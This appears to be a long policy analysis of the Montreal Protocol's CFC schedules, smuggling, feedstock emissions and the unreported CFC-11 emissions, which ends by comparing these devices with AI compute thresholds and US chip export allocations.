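Critics of the allowance argued that it flooded developing countries with cheap CFCs. A refrigerator maker has little reason to pay for new equipment and a more expensive refrigerant while the old one is plentiful. There is good evidence that supplies were too large. In 1999 the technology panel reported that surplus production had led to stockpiling, price discounts and aggressive marketing, which had made the phase-out difficult. The same year, UNEP's executive director told the Parties that world production capacity far exceeded demand.

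UNEP's *Decision XV/2* states that the Parties wanted enough supply to meet developing countries' needs, but not so much as to discourage them from giving up the chemicals. In 2003 the Parties asked for a study of needs and prices. The panel reported in 2004 that no developing country showed signs of a CFC shortage and that bulk prices were not rising. The Parties concluded that the lack of shortages and price rises might be slowing the adoption of alternatives.

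In UNEP's *Decision XVII/12* (2005), the Parties urged exporters to get written confirmation before each shipment that the buyer needed the CFCs and would not break its own limit by importing them. The letters of 1994 had come after the import, too late to stop it. The Parties also agreed to consider an earlier end to the allowance, but the treaty still has the Beijing dates.

The case against industrial exporters in particular is weaker. The panel blamed surplus production in both industrial and developing countries, and it expected developing countries' own production to exceed their use from 1999 to 2003. Prices also stayed flat through 2004, after the first Beijing cut. Ending industrial exports sooner would have reduced the surplus but might not have eliminated it.

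Developing countries were already switching away from CFCs. Their consumption fell by 21 per cent between 1995 and 1997, before they faced any limit. It might have fallen faster if CFCs had cost more, but the reports give no price series that would show how much faster.

The allowance could matter very little, as with halons. China more than doubled its halon output between 1994 and 1997, from 21,550 to 45,196 ODP tonnes. In 1997 it made 9,465 ODP tonnes more than it used, a surplus over two and a half times what all other developing countries consumed. The panel saw no need for industrial countries to produce any halons. It expected China's exports to keep prices low and to discourage other countries from setting up schemes to reuse old halon.

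### Smuggling

The allowance also let factories in industrial countries go on making CFCs that local buyers could no longer lawfully purchase. According to EIA, the European Union banned CFC production in 1995 except for essential uses and basic domestic needs, and the United States followed in 1996. Smuggling began at about the same time. American investigators found a series of illegal shipments centred on Miami, where one state attorney ranked CFCs second to cocaine among contraband by value.

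An industry history, *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, estimates illegal trade in the mid-1990s at up to 38,000 tons of CFCs a year, or 20 per cent of legal trade. If that is right, production under the allowance cannot have been the only source of the illegally traded CFCs. Industrial countries other than Russia made about 34,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1996, which was less than the gap between developing countries' own production and their consumption. Russia and developing countries were also still making CFCs.

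Smuggling is profitable when a chemical is scarce and expensive in one country and plentiful in another. Developing countries' later deadlines would have created that difference even if industrial countries had exported nothing. The allowance probably widened it by adding to the surplus, and it gave traders another legal source of new CFCs to divert. EPA banned domestic sales of CFCs made under the allowance, but the ban could not stop a foreign buyer from sending them back illegally.

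By 2006 smuggling had spread to the countries that the allowance was meant to help. UNEP estimated that smugglers were bringing up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into developing countries, which had been required to halve their consumption in 2005. That is about a third of the 41,400 ODP tonnes the panel had expected them to consume. Smuggled CFCs are missing from a government's records even if it confirms every lawful import in writing.

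### Did the allowance prevent new plants?

Defenders of the allowance could answer that it was better to make a tonne in an existing American factory than in a new one elsewhere. EPA used this argument for methyl bromide in 2005. The amount released would be the same either way, but a new plant would add capacity that someone would later have to close, and its owners would have a reason to resist the phase-out.

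Most importing countries never became CFC producers. Production figures for the late 1990s are consistent with this. Developing countries made 99,800 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1995 and 100,600 in 1997. About three quarters came from Asia, mainly China and India, and the rest from Central and South America.

But the allowance did not stop the two largest developing countries from producing the chemicals themselves. Both had home markets big enough to support their own plants, and China's halon output doubled while industrial countries still had the right to export. The steady CFC figures may also be due less to the allowance than to the Parties' decision in December 1995 that no country should install new capacity for CFCs, halons or the chemicals added in 1990. That decision did not stop existing plants from producing more, and China's halon output rose again in 1996 and 1997.

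Funding was more effective than the allowance in developing countries that already had plants. By June 1999, the fund that pays developing countries' costs had approved projects to end CFC and halon production in China and was negotiating with India over CFCs. The allowance mattered more to countries without plants, because they could import what they needed for a few years instead of building a factory that would soon have to close.

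The panel also thought it better for the environment to keep the industrial plants with the best emission controls running. Factories make CFC-11 and CFC-12 from carbon tetrachloride, which itself depletes ozone, and some of it escapes. The panel found that these losses were usually larger in developing countries' plants.

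## Did the capped quantities fall, and did the atmosphere follow?

The reported quantities have fallen almost to zero. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat said that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, a figure that covers only what the treaty limits.

Industrial countries cut CFCs first. In 1986 the United States and the European Community together made roughly 750,000 ODP tonnes of the five original CFCs. In 1997, the year after industrial countries had to end ordinary production, the whole world made 157,620 ODP tonnes, according to UNEP. Developing countries made about 100,600 of these, which leaves some 57,000 for all industrial countries, including Russia, so their production had fallen by at least 92 per cent since 1986. Consumption fell even further, and by 2004 the Community's CFC consumption was less than a thousandth of its baseline.

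Developing countries increased their consumption before they reduced it. They consumed about 140,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, and 159,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs alone in 1995. Their CFC consumption then fell to about 126,000 ODP tonnes in 1997, two years before the freeze on it began. Their CFC limit reached zero in 2010.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In developing countries, both began falling that year, just after the 2020–22 baseline period and before any of these countries faced a freeze. The decline could reflect inflated baselines or early preparation for the limits.

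### Chlorine and the ozone hole

To compare the atmosphere with the treaty's figures, scientists combine all the ozone-depleting gases into one number, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, give the general form, which uses the same ingredients as the formula for ODP:

EESC = sum over gases of (chlorine atoms + α × bromine atoms) × share released × concentration

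α is again bromine's destructiveness relative to chlorine, usually set at 60 outside the polar regions, and the concentration is that of air that entered the stratosphere some years earlier. If this air contains 500 parts per trillion of CFC-12 and 3 of halon-1301, then with the release shares given earlier, CFC-12 contributes 2 × 0.23 × 500 = 230 parts per trillion and the halon contributes 60 × 0.28 × 3, or about 50. Recovery is usually measured against the 1980 level of EESC.

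Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the decline since then at about a third, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The decline is slow because the gases last so long. If all emissions had stopped in 2000, 62 per cent of the CFC-11 and 78 per cent of the CFC-12 then in the air would still have been there in 2025.

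The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to progress from one year to the next. The hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season (NOAA, 2026). Chlorine had hardly changed between the two years. An unusually large and powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, had enlarged the area where ozone loss could occur. Elsewhere too, Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, identify air movement in the lower stratosphere as the main cause of variation over periods shorter than a year.

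Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, said that the 2026 ozone hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels. On that estimate, their decline made the hole about 12 per cent smaller than it would have been in the same weather.

Based on the 2022 scientific assessment, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 in the rest of the world if current policies remain in place.

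### How much did the schedules do?

The schedules were one of several pressures on CFCs. Companies also developed substitutes, governments passed their own laws, a fund paid developing countries' costs, and trade bans penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. These causes are hard to separate, because many of the national laws implemented the treaty and chemical companies invested in substitutes partly because the treaty set dates for the cuts.

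In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler compared countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s and found that richer and politically freer countries had cut more. They concluded that the treaty may have been largely symbolic, since countries were already voluntarily cutting emissions by more than it required. That conclusion is reasonable for a period when the treaty imposed at most a freeze, but governments and firms already knew that deeper cuts were coming, so some of the voluntary reductions may have been early compliance. The study also ends before the 1990s, when countries had to give up the CFC uses that were harder to replace.

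By 1987, before the treaty took effect, growth in other uses and other countries had cancelled out most of the reduction from American aerosols, which suggests that a limit on the total mattered.

The treaty also left some uses of the same chemicals unlimited, which allows a rough comparison. Controlled uses have fallen almost to zero, while unlimited use as feedstock rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is rough because a firm can clean a circuit board without CFC-113 more easily than it can make certain plastics without their raw materials, and because some of the feedstock went into substitutes for CFCs. Still, it makes it unlikely that industry was simply abandoning these chemicals for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

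Money probably mattered most in developing countries, whose CFC consumption was already falling before their limits began. In November 2026 the Parties agreed on a 2027–29 budget of $695 million for the Multilateral Fund, including $360 million of new money. For HFCs, the fund has so far approved first-stage plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries.

The effect of the trade bans is harder to assess because every country eventually joined the Protocol, leaving no permanent outsiders for comparison. Industrial countries also adopted the baseline, the basket and the dated cuts together, so it is impossible to tell from the decline in their totals how much each contributed.

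Costs were also lower than forecast, which made it easier for governments to tighten the limits. Hart Hodges compared two estimates in *Falling Prices* (1997), a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. In 1988, halving CFC production within ten years was expected to cost $3.55 a kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to end production by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen 31 per cent to $2.45. Both figures are predictions, not records of what firms finally paid.

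One likely reason is that early forecasts could include only known substitutes. Hodges found that industry adopted some substitutes within two years when it had expected to wait eight or nine. A substitute's high price per kilogram also overstates its cost if users need less of it. Suppose a firm buys 100 kilograms of solvent a year at $2 per kilogram, and the substitute costs $6. If the firm also seals its equipment and recycles, so that it needs only 30 kilograms, its yearly solvent bill falls from $200 to $180.

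### Feedstock and by-products

The Parties excluded feedstock because factories convert it into other substances instead of releasing it, but some escapes into the air first. Reimann and colleagues attribute the decision not to control these losses to two assumptions, that they were only 0.5 per cent of production and that feedstock use would decline. The treaty's technology panel published the 0.5 per cent estimate in 1994, after the London meeting had amended the definition of production, so it better explains why the Parties kept the exclusion than why they adopted it. The estimate also applied to well-designed and well-managed plants, which may not have been typical.

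Current estimates of the losses are much higher. For most feedstocks they come to 3.6 per cent of production, made up of 2.5 per cent during manufacture, 0.5 per cent in distribution and 0.6 per cent when another factory uses the chemical. For carbon tetrachloride the figure is 4.3 per cent. Anyone who had assumed in 2000 that use would stay constant and losses would be 0.5 per cent would have underestimated the tonnage escaping in 2024 by a factor of about

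2.63 × (3.6 ÷ 0.5) = 19

Carbon tetrachloride is the clearest example of emissions continuing after a phase-out. Countries ended its emissive uses in 2010, but air measurements implied that tens of thousands of tonnes a year were still escaping between 2010 and 2023. Feedstock losses of 0.5 per cent, by-products and old landfills could not account for that amount. Scientists therefore raised their estimate of feedstock losses to 4.3 per cent, partly to close the gap, so the estimate is not fully independent of the air measurements. Even with the higher estimate, about 21,000 tonnes of emissions in 2022 came from legacy sites or had no known source. The 3.6 per cent estimate for other feedstocks is better supported, because comparing emissions inferred from the air with reported production gives 2 to 4 per cent, and adding up losses at each stage gives a result within that range.

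Some of the growth in feedstock use results from the treaty, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), short-lived refrigerants that replace HFCs. Other growth has little to do with cooling. Manufacturers also use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries, and HCFC-22 to make non-stick polymers.

Reimann and colleagues projected emissions under three rates of loss from 2024 onwards. The figures below cover emissions, from all sources, of the chemicals used as feedstocks. These emissions were about 90,000 ODP tonnes in 2024.

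| Feedstock losses | Emissions in 2050 (thousand ODP tonnes) | EESC returns to its 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 63 | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

At current rates, feedstock and by-products would add 48,000 ODP tonnes in 2050, about 4 per cent of the weighted total scientists calculated for 1985. Recovery would come seven years later (range six to eleven) than if losses were 0.5 per cent.

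The forecast depends heavily on demand. For several chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, it assumes that growth stops after 2034. If all feedstock use grew until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. The loss rate for halon-1301, which is used to make an insecticide and some medicines, is also uncertain. The technology panel has discussed a rate of 26 per cent, which would delay recovery by a further four years, but Reimann and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive and used 3.6 per cent. New rules could not recover the full seven years, because the comparison assumes that plants had already cut their losses in 2024.

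By-products are chemicals that form unintentionally while a factory makes something else. In 1992 the Parties decided that insignificant quantities of by-products and traces of unreacted feedstock did not count as controlled substances. This spared governments from measuring every impurity, but a small percentage of a large output can still be a large quantity. Making the raw material for PVC plastic released about 5,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2022. Making HFC-125 releases CFC-115 equal to roughly 0.8 per cent of the HFC produced. Factories could separate and destroy these by-products, since no current process uses them.

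The Parties have discussed feedstocks but have been slow to act. IISD reported that they postponed a decision at their November 2025 meeting.

### Banks

A bank is the stock of a chemical that remains in old equipment, foam and storage. The schedules leave banks out because each tonne already counted as consumption in the year it was supplied. Including its later escape would count the same tonne against a country twice. It would also require measuring emissions, and the negotiators had chosen to limit supply because emissions are difficult to measure.

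The scientific assessments model a bank using two quantities, the share that leaks each year and the share of new production that enters it. Suppose that Norland's buildings contain 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam, that 4 per cent of what remains leaks each year, and that no new foam contains any. The bank emits 4,000 tonnes in the first year. After 20 years it still holds 44,000 tonnes and emits almost 1,800 a year, even though Norland's calculated consumption has been zero throughout.

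The banks of CFC-11, meaning the gas still held in existing foam and equipment, are large. Montzka and colleagues estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021) that about 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 escaped worldwide in 2019, nine years after the last general deadline for ending production. Most of it probably came from banks.

Governments can still reduce these emissions by collecting and destroying old chemicals, but the schedules do not require them to. The fund is helping 127 developing countries to list their banks and plan how to collect and dispose of the contents, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

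### Why the recovery date keeps moving

In 2006 scientists expected equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) outside the polar regions to return to its 1980 level in 2049. In 2022 they expected this to happen in 2066, 17 years later, so recovery was no closer than it had been in 2006. To find out why the date had moved, Lickley and colleagues recalculated the projections in five successive assessments. They first applied the newest EESC formula to all of them, which reduced the delay to 12.6 years, and then changed the other assumptions separately.

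| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay (years) |
|---|---|
| New formula for EESC | 4.4 |
| Different methods of estimating banks | 4 |
| Longer atmospheric lifetimes | 3.5 |
| Higher carbon tetrachloride emissions | 3 |
| Corrected records of past concentrations | 1 |
| Other causes | 1 |

Roughly nine of the 17 years come from the new formula, the longer lifetime estimates and the corrected records. These changes reflect better scientific understanding rather than a worsening atmosphere. For example, scientists raised the estimated lifetime of CFC-11 from 45 years to 52.

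Banks and carbon tetrachloride account for another seven years, because the earlier assessments underestimated how much would escape. The 2006 assessment assumed that carbon tetrachloride emissions would reach zero by 2015, whereas the 2022 assessment assumed that they would level off at 15,000 tonnes a year from 2030.

Countries breaking the rules caused very little of the delay in ozone recovery. In the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, Megan Lickley said that cheating had played only a minor role in ozone depletion. Most of the excess emissions came from chemicals that companies had made legally.

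### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody had reported

The largest known breach came to light through measurements of the air. The method rearranges the equation for a gas's stock, S, given earlier:

E = dS/dt + S/τ

Emissions equal the change in the stock plus the amount that natural processes remove. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years, natural processes remove 100,000 tonnes a year. If the stock is falling by 40,000 tonnes a year, emissions must be 60,000 tonnes a year. If the fall slows to 25,000, emissions have risen to 75,000, even if governments have reported no increase.

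The estimated rise in emissions is more reliable than either total. If the true lifetime is 55 years, removal is only about 91,000 tonnes and emissions rose from 51,000 to 66,000 tonnes. Both totals are lower, but the increase is still 15,000 tonnes.

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. In 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, by Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues, showed that the gas's atmospheric concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 but only about half as fast after that. Their simplest model implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent.

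Changes in how air moves through the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys CFC-11, could also have slowed the decline. Using more detailed models, the researchers estimated that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But they had other evidence of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which points to a source in the north, because air takes about a year to mix between the two. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. The researchers considered leaks from old foam an unlikely explanation and suspected unreported production, probably in eastern Asia.

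Remote stations such as Mauna Loa measure well-mixed air, which helps in estimating global emissions but makes it hard to locate a factory. To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are sometimes downwind of China. When polluted air arrived, they used wind models to trace where it had been, then estimated which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the peaks in the measurements.

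*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. The paper found no significant increase in the other regions that could be monitored, but much of the world had no suitable station nearby, so the origin of the rest of the rise remained unknown.

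The CFC-11 was probably used to make insulating foam. In 2018 the campaign group EIA reported that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using it for this purpose. This fits the measurements, although we cannot tell from the companies' statements how much China as a whole was using. Foam keeps much of its CFC-11 for years, so production must have been greater than emissions, and the rest went into new banks.

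China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and emissions fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its 2014–17 average. Montzka and colleagues reported that world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–12 average. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement ended most of the illegal production, but the rise had gone undetected for about six years.

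At its peak, the unexplained increase equalled only about 1 per cent of the world's 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons, and it was well below the 48,000 ODP tonnes a year that feedstock and by-products could add by 2050. But reported production could not have revealed the breach, because it was close to zero while emissions were rising.

### Gaps in the monitoring network

Reimann and colleagues used global estimates based on air from 15 sites run by two networks, AGAGE and NOAA. The sites range from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, but none is in Africa, South America or mainland Asia. They are enough to estimate global emissions of a long-lived gas. To trace emissions to a region, scientists need frequent measurements close to possible sources, as they had in Korea and Japan.

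At their November 2026 meeting, the Parties discussed adding monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South. They disagreed on issues including the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. Two months earlier, WMO had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

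The Ozone Secretariat describes a continuing gap for another gas, HFC-23, between the emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. HFC-23 is a by-product that factories must destroy as far as practicable. In November 2026 the Parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged, but did not require, countries to share emissions estimates based on observations.

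## Which of these devices could carry over to limits on AI computing power?

A rule can use computing power as a threshold, which determines which models or companies a law covers, or as a cap, which limits a total. The ozone schedules are caps, but most AI laws use thresholds.

A threshold does not limit how much computation anyone uses. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A company that trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in all, yet the law covers none of them. If the law capped the company's total at 10^25 FLOP a year, the company could train only one of these models each year.

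### Thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then evaluate the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

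The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so the law uses a plain count and not a weighted sum. For many language models, developers can use an approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

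A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, and the model is already in the high-risk class, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, stays below the one-third limit.

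California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. For example, a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

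The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same count and the same revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Weights operations? | Provision for updating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No | The Commission amends it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature from 2027 |
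| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Yearly report from 2028, which may recommend changes |

The EU procedure is the closest to the ozone treaty's adjustments, because the Commission can change the number without a new act. An earlier version of the California bill also let the state's attorney general change which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations.

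### Weighting chips by bit length

American export rules do use a weighted measure, total processing performance (TPP). It applies to chips and not to training runs:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in a second. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the results are:

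| Bit length | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

In a plain count, the chip would score twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, but the weighting makes the two scores almost equal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance per unit of area is high enough. Without the second test, a firm could replace one controlled chip with three smaller ones.

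TPP measures how fast a chip can compute, while a FLOP count measures how many operations a training run took. Training a given model at 8 bits instead of 16 takes about the same number of operations but roughly half the time.

The United States has already had to replace one weighted measure of computer performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that the old measure, composite theoretical performance, had not kept up with changes in computer design. It weighted machines built from cheap, widely available processors the same as specialized high-performance computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations of 64 bits or more, so it excludes the 8-bit and 16-bit operations that AI chips mostly perform.

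The bureau introduced separate controls on AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote the criteria a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). By contrast, the treaty's weights for the five original CFCs have not changed since 1987.

### The country allocations of January 2025

The bureau's 2025 framework, often called the diffusion rule, came much closer to a cap. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries and territories. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under stricter rules. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

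790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

The US government would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and then refuse them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The government could double the allocation of a country that gave security assurances.

The allocation covered the total installed over the three years, not yearly imports. A chip that broke or left the country no longer counted toward it. A cap on the total suits chips better than a yearly limit because chips work for years. Under a constant yearly import limit, the number in use would keep growing at first, much as a long-lived gas builds up in the atmosphere when emissions are held constant.

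Companies that met security conditions could get far larger allocations, separately in each country:

| Period | Allocation per company in each country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These amounts did not count toward the national allocation, and several companies could use them in the same country, so the national total had no fixed limit. In 2027 a country with three approved companies could have had nearly a million H100s in those companies' data centres, plus the 50,000 under its own allocation. Each small buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

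Companies from the United States and its listed allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres around the world. They could place at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 1,000 million TPP could install no more than 70 million in Brazil, for example, but that limit would rise as the company grew.

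The allocations never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that this announcement only began the rescission and left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

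The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the old rule was still unenforced and not formally rescinded in mid-2026. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in late August still includes instructions for applicants whose buyers are in countries with TPP allocations.

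### The volume limit of January 2026

A narrower volume limit is in force for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register (2026), ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The government now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users, and an independent laboratory must test samples of the chips.

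If a company ships 400,000 H200s to American users, it may send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. Those 200,000 chips would total about 3.2 billion TPP, four times the allocation that most countries had under the diffusion rule. The limit is a share of American shipments, so it doubles if they double. It also applies to each product separately, so an exporter cannot send more of one chip by sending less of another.

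### Weights and baskets for chips

The bureau and the state legislatures give national security or public safety as the reasons for these rules. The parallels below with the Montreal Protocol's devices are inferences that neither the bureau nor the legislatures make themselves.

The diffusion rule used total processing performance (TPP) to convert different chips into one unit, so that a single limit could cover them all. The Montreal Protocol uses ozone depletion potential (ODP) in the same way for chemicals. The national allocation was therefore a basket, which a country could fill with about 50,000 H100s or about 158,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992. Separate quotas for each chip model would have become obsolete whenever a manufacturer released a new one.

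Weighting chips by TPP leaves out memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a language model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates text. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so the two have almost the same TPP, but the H200's memory is about 40 per cent faster. A country limited only by TPP would do better to buy H200s. The ozone treaty's weights have a similar flaw, but the ozone loss from a kilogram of CFC-12 does not depend on the buyer's purpose. A chip's usefulness depends on whether the buyer wants to train models or run them, and the same chip can do both.

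### Baselines and steps

The diffusion rule did not use past purchases as a baseline. Every country had the same default allocation, so India received no more than Luxembourg, which has about one two-thousandth of its population. The bureau based the company allocations on the size of the clusters, or groups of linked chips, needed to train the largest models, and aimed to keep those companies about 12 months behind the most advanced developers.

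Past use would be harder to use as a baseline for computing power than it was for CFCs. Scientists expected CFC use to grow by about 3 per cent a year without a treaty, so a baseline one or two years old was still close to current use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, leading AI developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year. If a country's computing power doubles every year, a freeze at the level of two years earlier means an immediate cut of 75 per cent. A baseline set in a future year would avoid that cut, but it would give countries and companies a reason to stockpile chips before the limit began.

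Grandfathering would also last longer for AI. The CFC schedules gave heavy users larger allowances only until every country's limit reached zero. Hardly anyone wants to end AI computing, so a country that had few chips in the baseline year would stay behind indefinitely unless the rules let it catch up.

The company allocations in the diffusion rule rose in steps, increasing eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, because the bureau expected the most advanced clusters to keep growing. The schedule was closer to a managed delay than to a phase-out.

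Downward steps would also have a different effect on substitutes if they were applied to computing power. The treaty's cuts encouraged chemical companies to develop refrigerants and solvents that did less damage to ozone. The obvious substitute for computing power is a more efficient algorithm, which produces the same capability with fewer operations and so undermines the limit if its aim is to restrict what AI systems can do.

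### Transfers and supply to other countries

Transfers of computing rights could save money, as transfers of CFC production did. A country with expensive electricity could transfer part of its allocation to one with cheap electricity without changing their combined total. Moving chips between countries already had a similar effect under the diffusion rule, since relocated chips stopped counting in the country they left.

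A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever it is made, but the location of chips matters. If two countries with 50,000 H100s each pool their rights in one place, they can build a cluster of 100,000 and use twice as many FLOP to train a model in the same time. That would not breach a cap on the world total, but it could defeat a rule meant to keep clusters small. A transfer system for chips would therefore also need a limit on the size of each cluster.

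The counterpart of the basic domestic needs allowance would be extra computing power in a country with chips, reserved for users in countries without them. The diffusion rule partly achieved this without a special allowance, because it imposed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet. A country at its chip limit could still use models running elsewhere.

It would be difficult to know who uses such an allowance. Customs officers can check the destination of a CFC shipment, but a data centre can switch from serving a hospital in Kenya to serving a company in California within seconds. The January 2026 rule addresses part of this problem by requiring buyers of chips in China to screen their remote customers, and exporters to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. An allowance for poorer countries would need similar records and someone to check them.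 Air measurements exposed the unreported CFC-11, but they could not reveal unreported computation in the same way.

The diffusion rule also had something like the treaty's feedstock exclusion. Most private companies outside the embargoed countries needed no licence to receive chips for developing, producing or storing computing hardware, and these chips did not count toward a country's cap. Exporters had to record how many of these chips entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months. Feedstock losses under the ozone treaty were much larger than expected.

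### The main objection: a FLOP buys more each year

An ODP depends on chemistry that changes little, and scientists have usually revised their estimates by modest amounts. The AI capability obtainable from a FLOP can change much faster because it depends on human ingenuity.

Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a country with a fixed allocation of 790 million TPP could do what would have taken 6.3 billion TPP at the start, which is more than the largest company allocation in the diffusion rule. A limit on chips also gives developers a stronger reason to look for such methods, whereas restricting a chemical does not make it more harmful.

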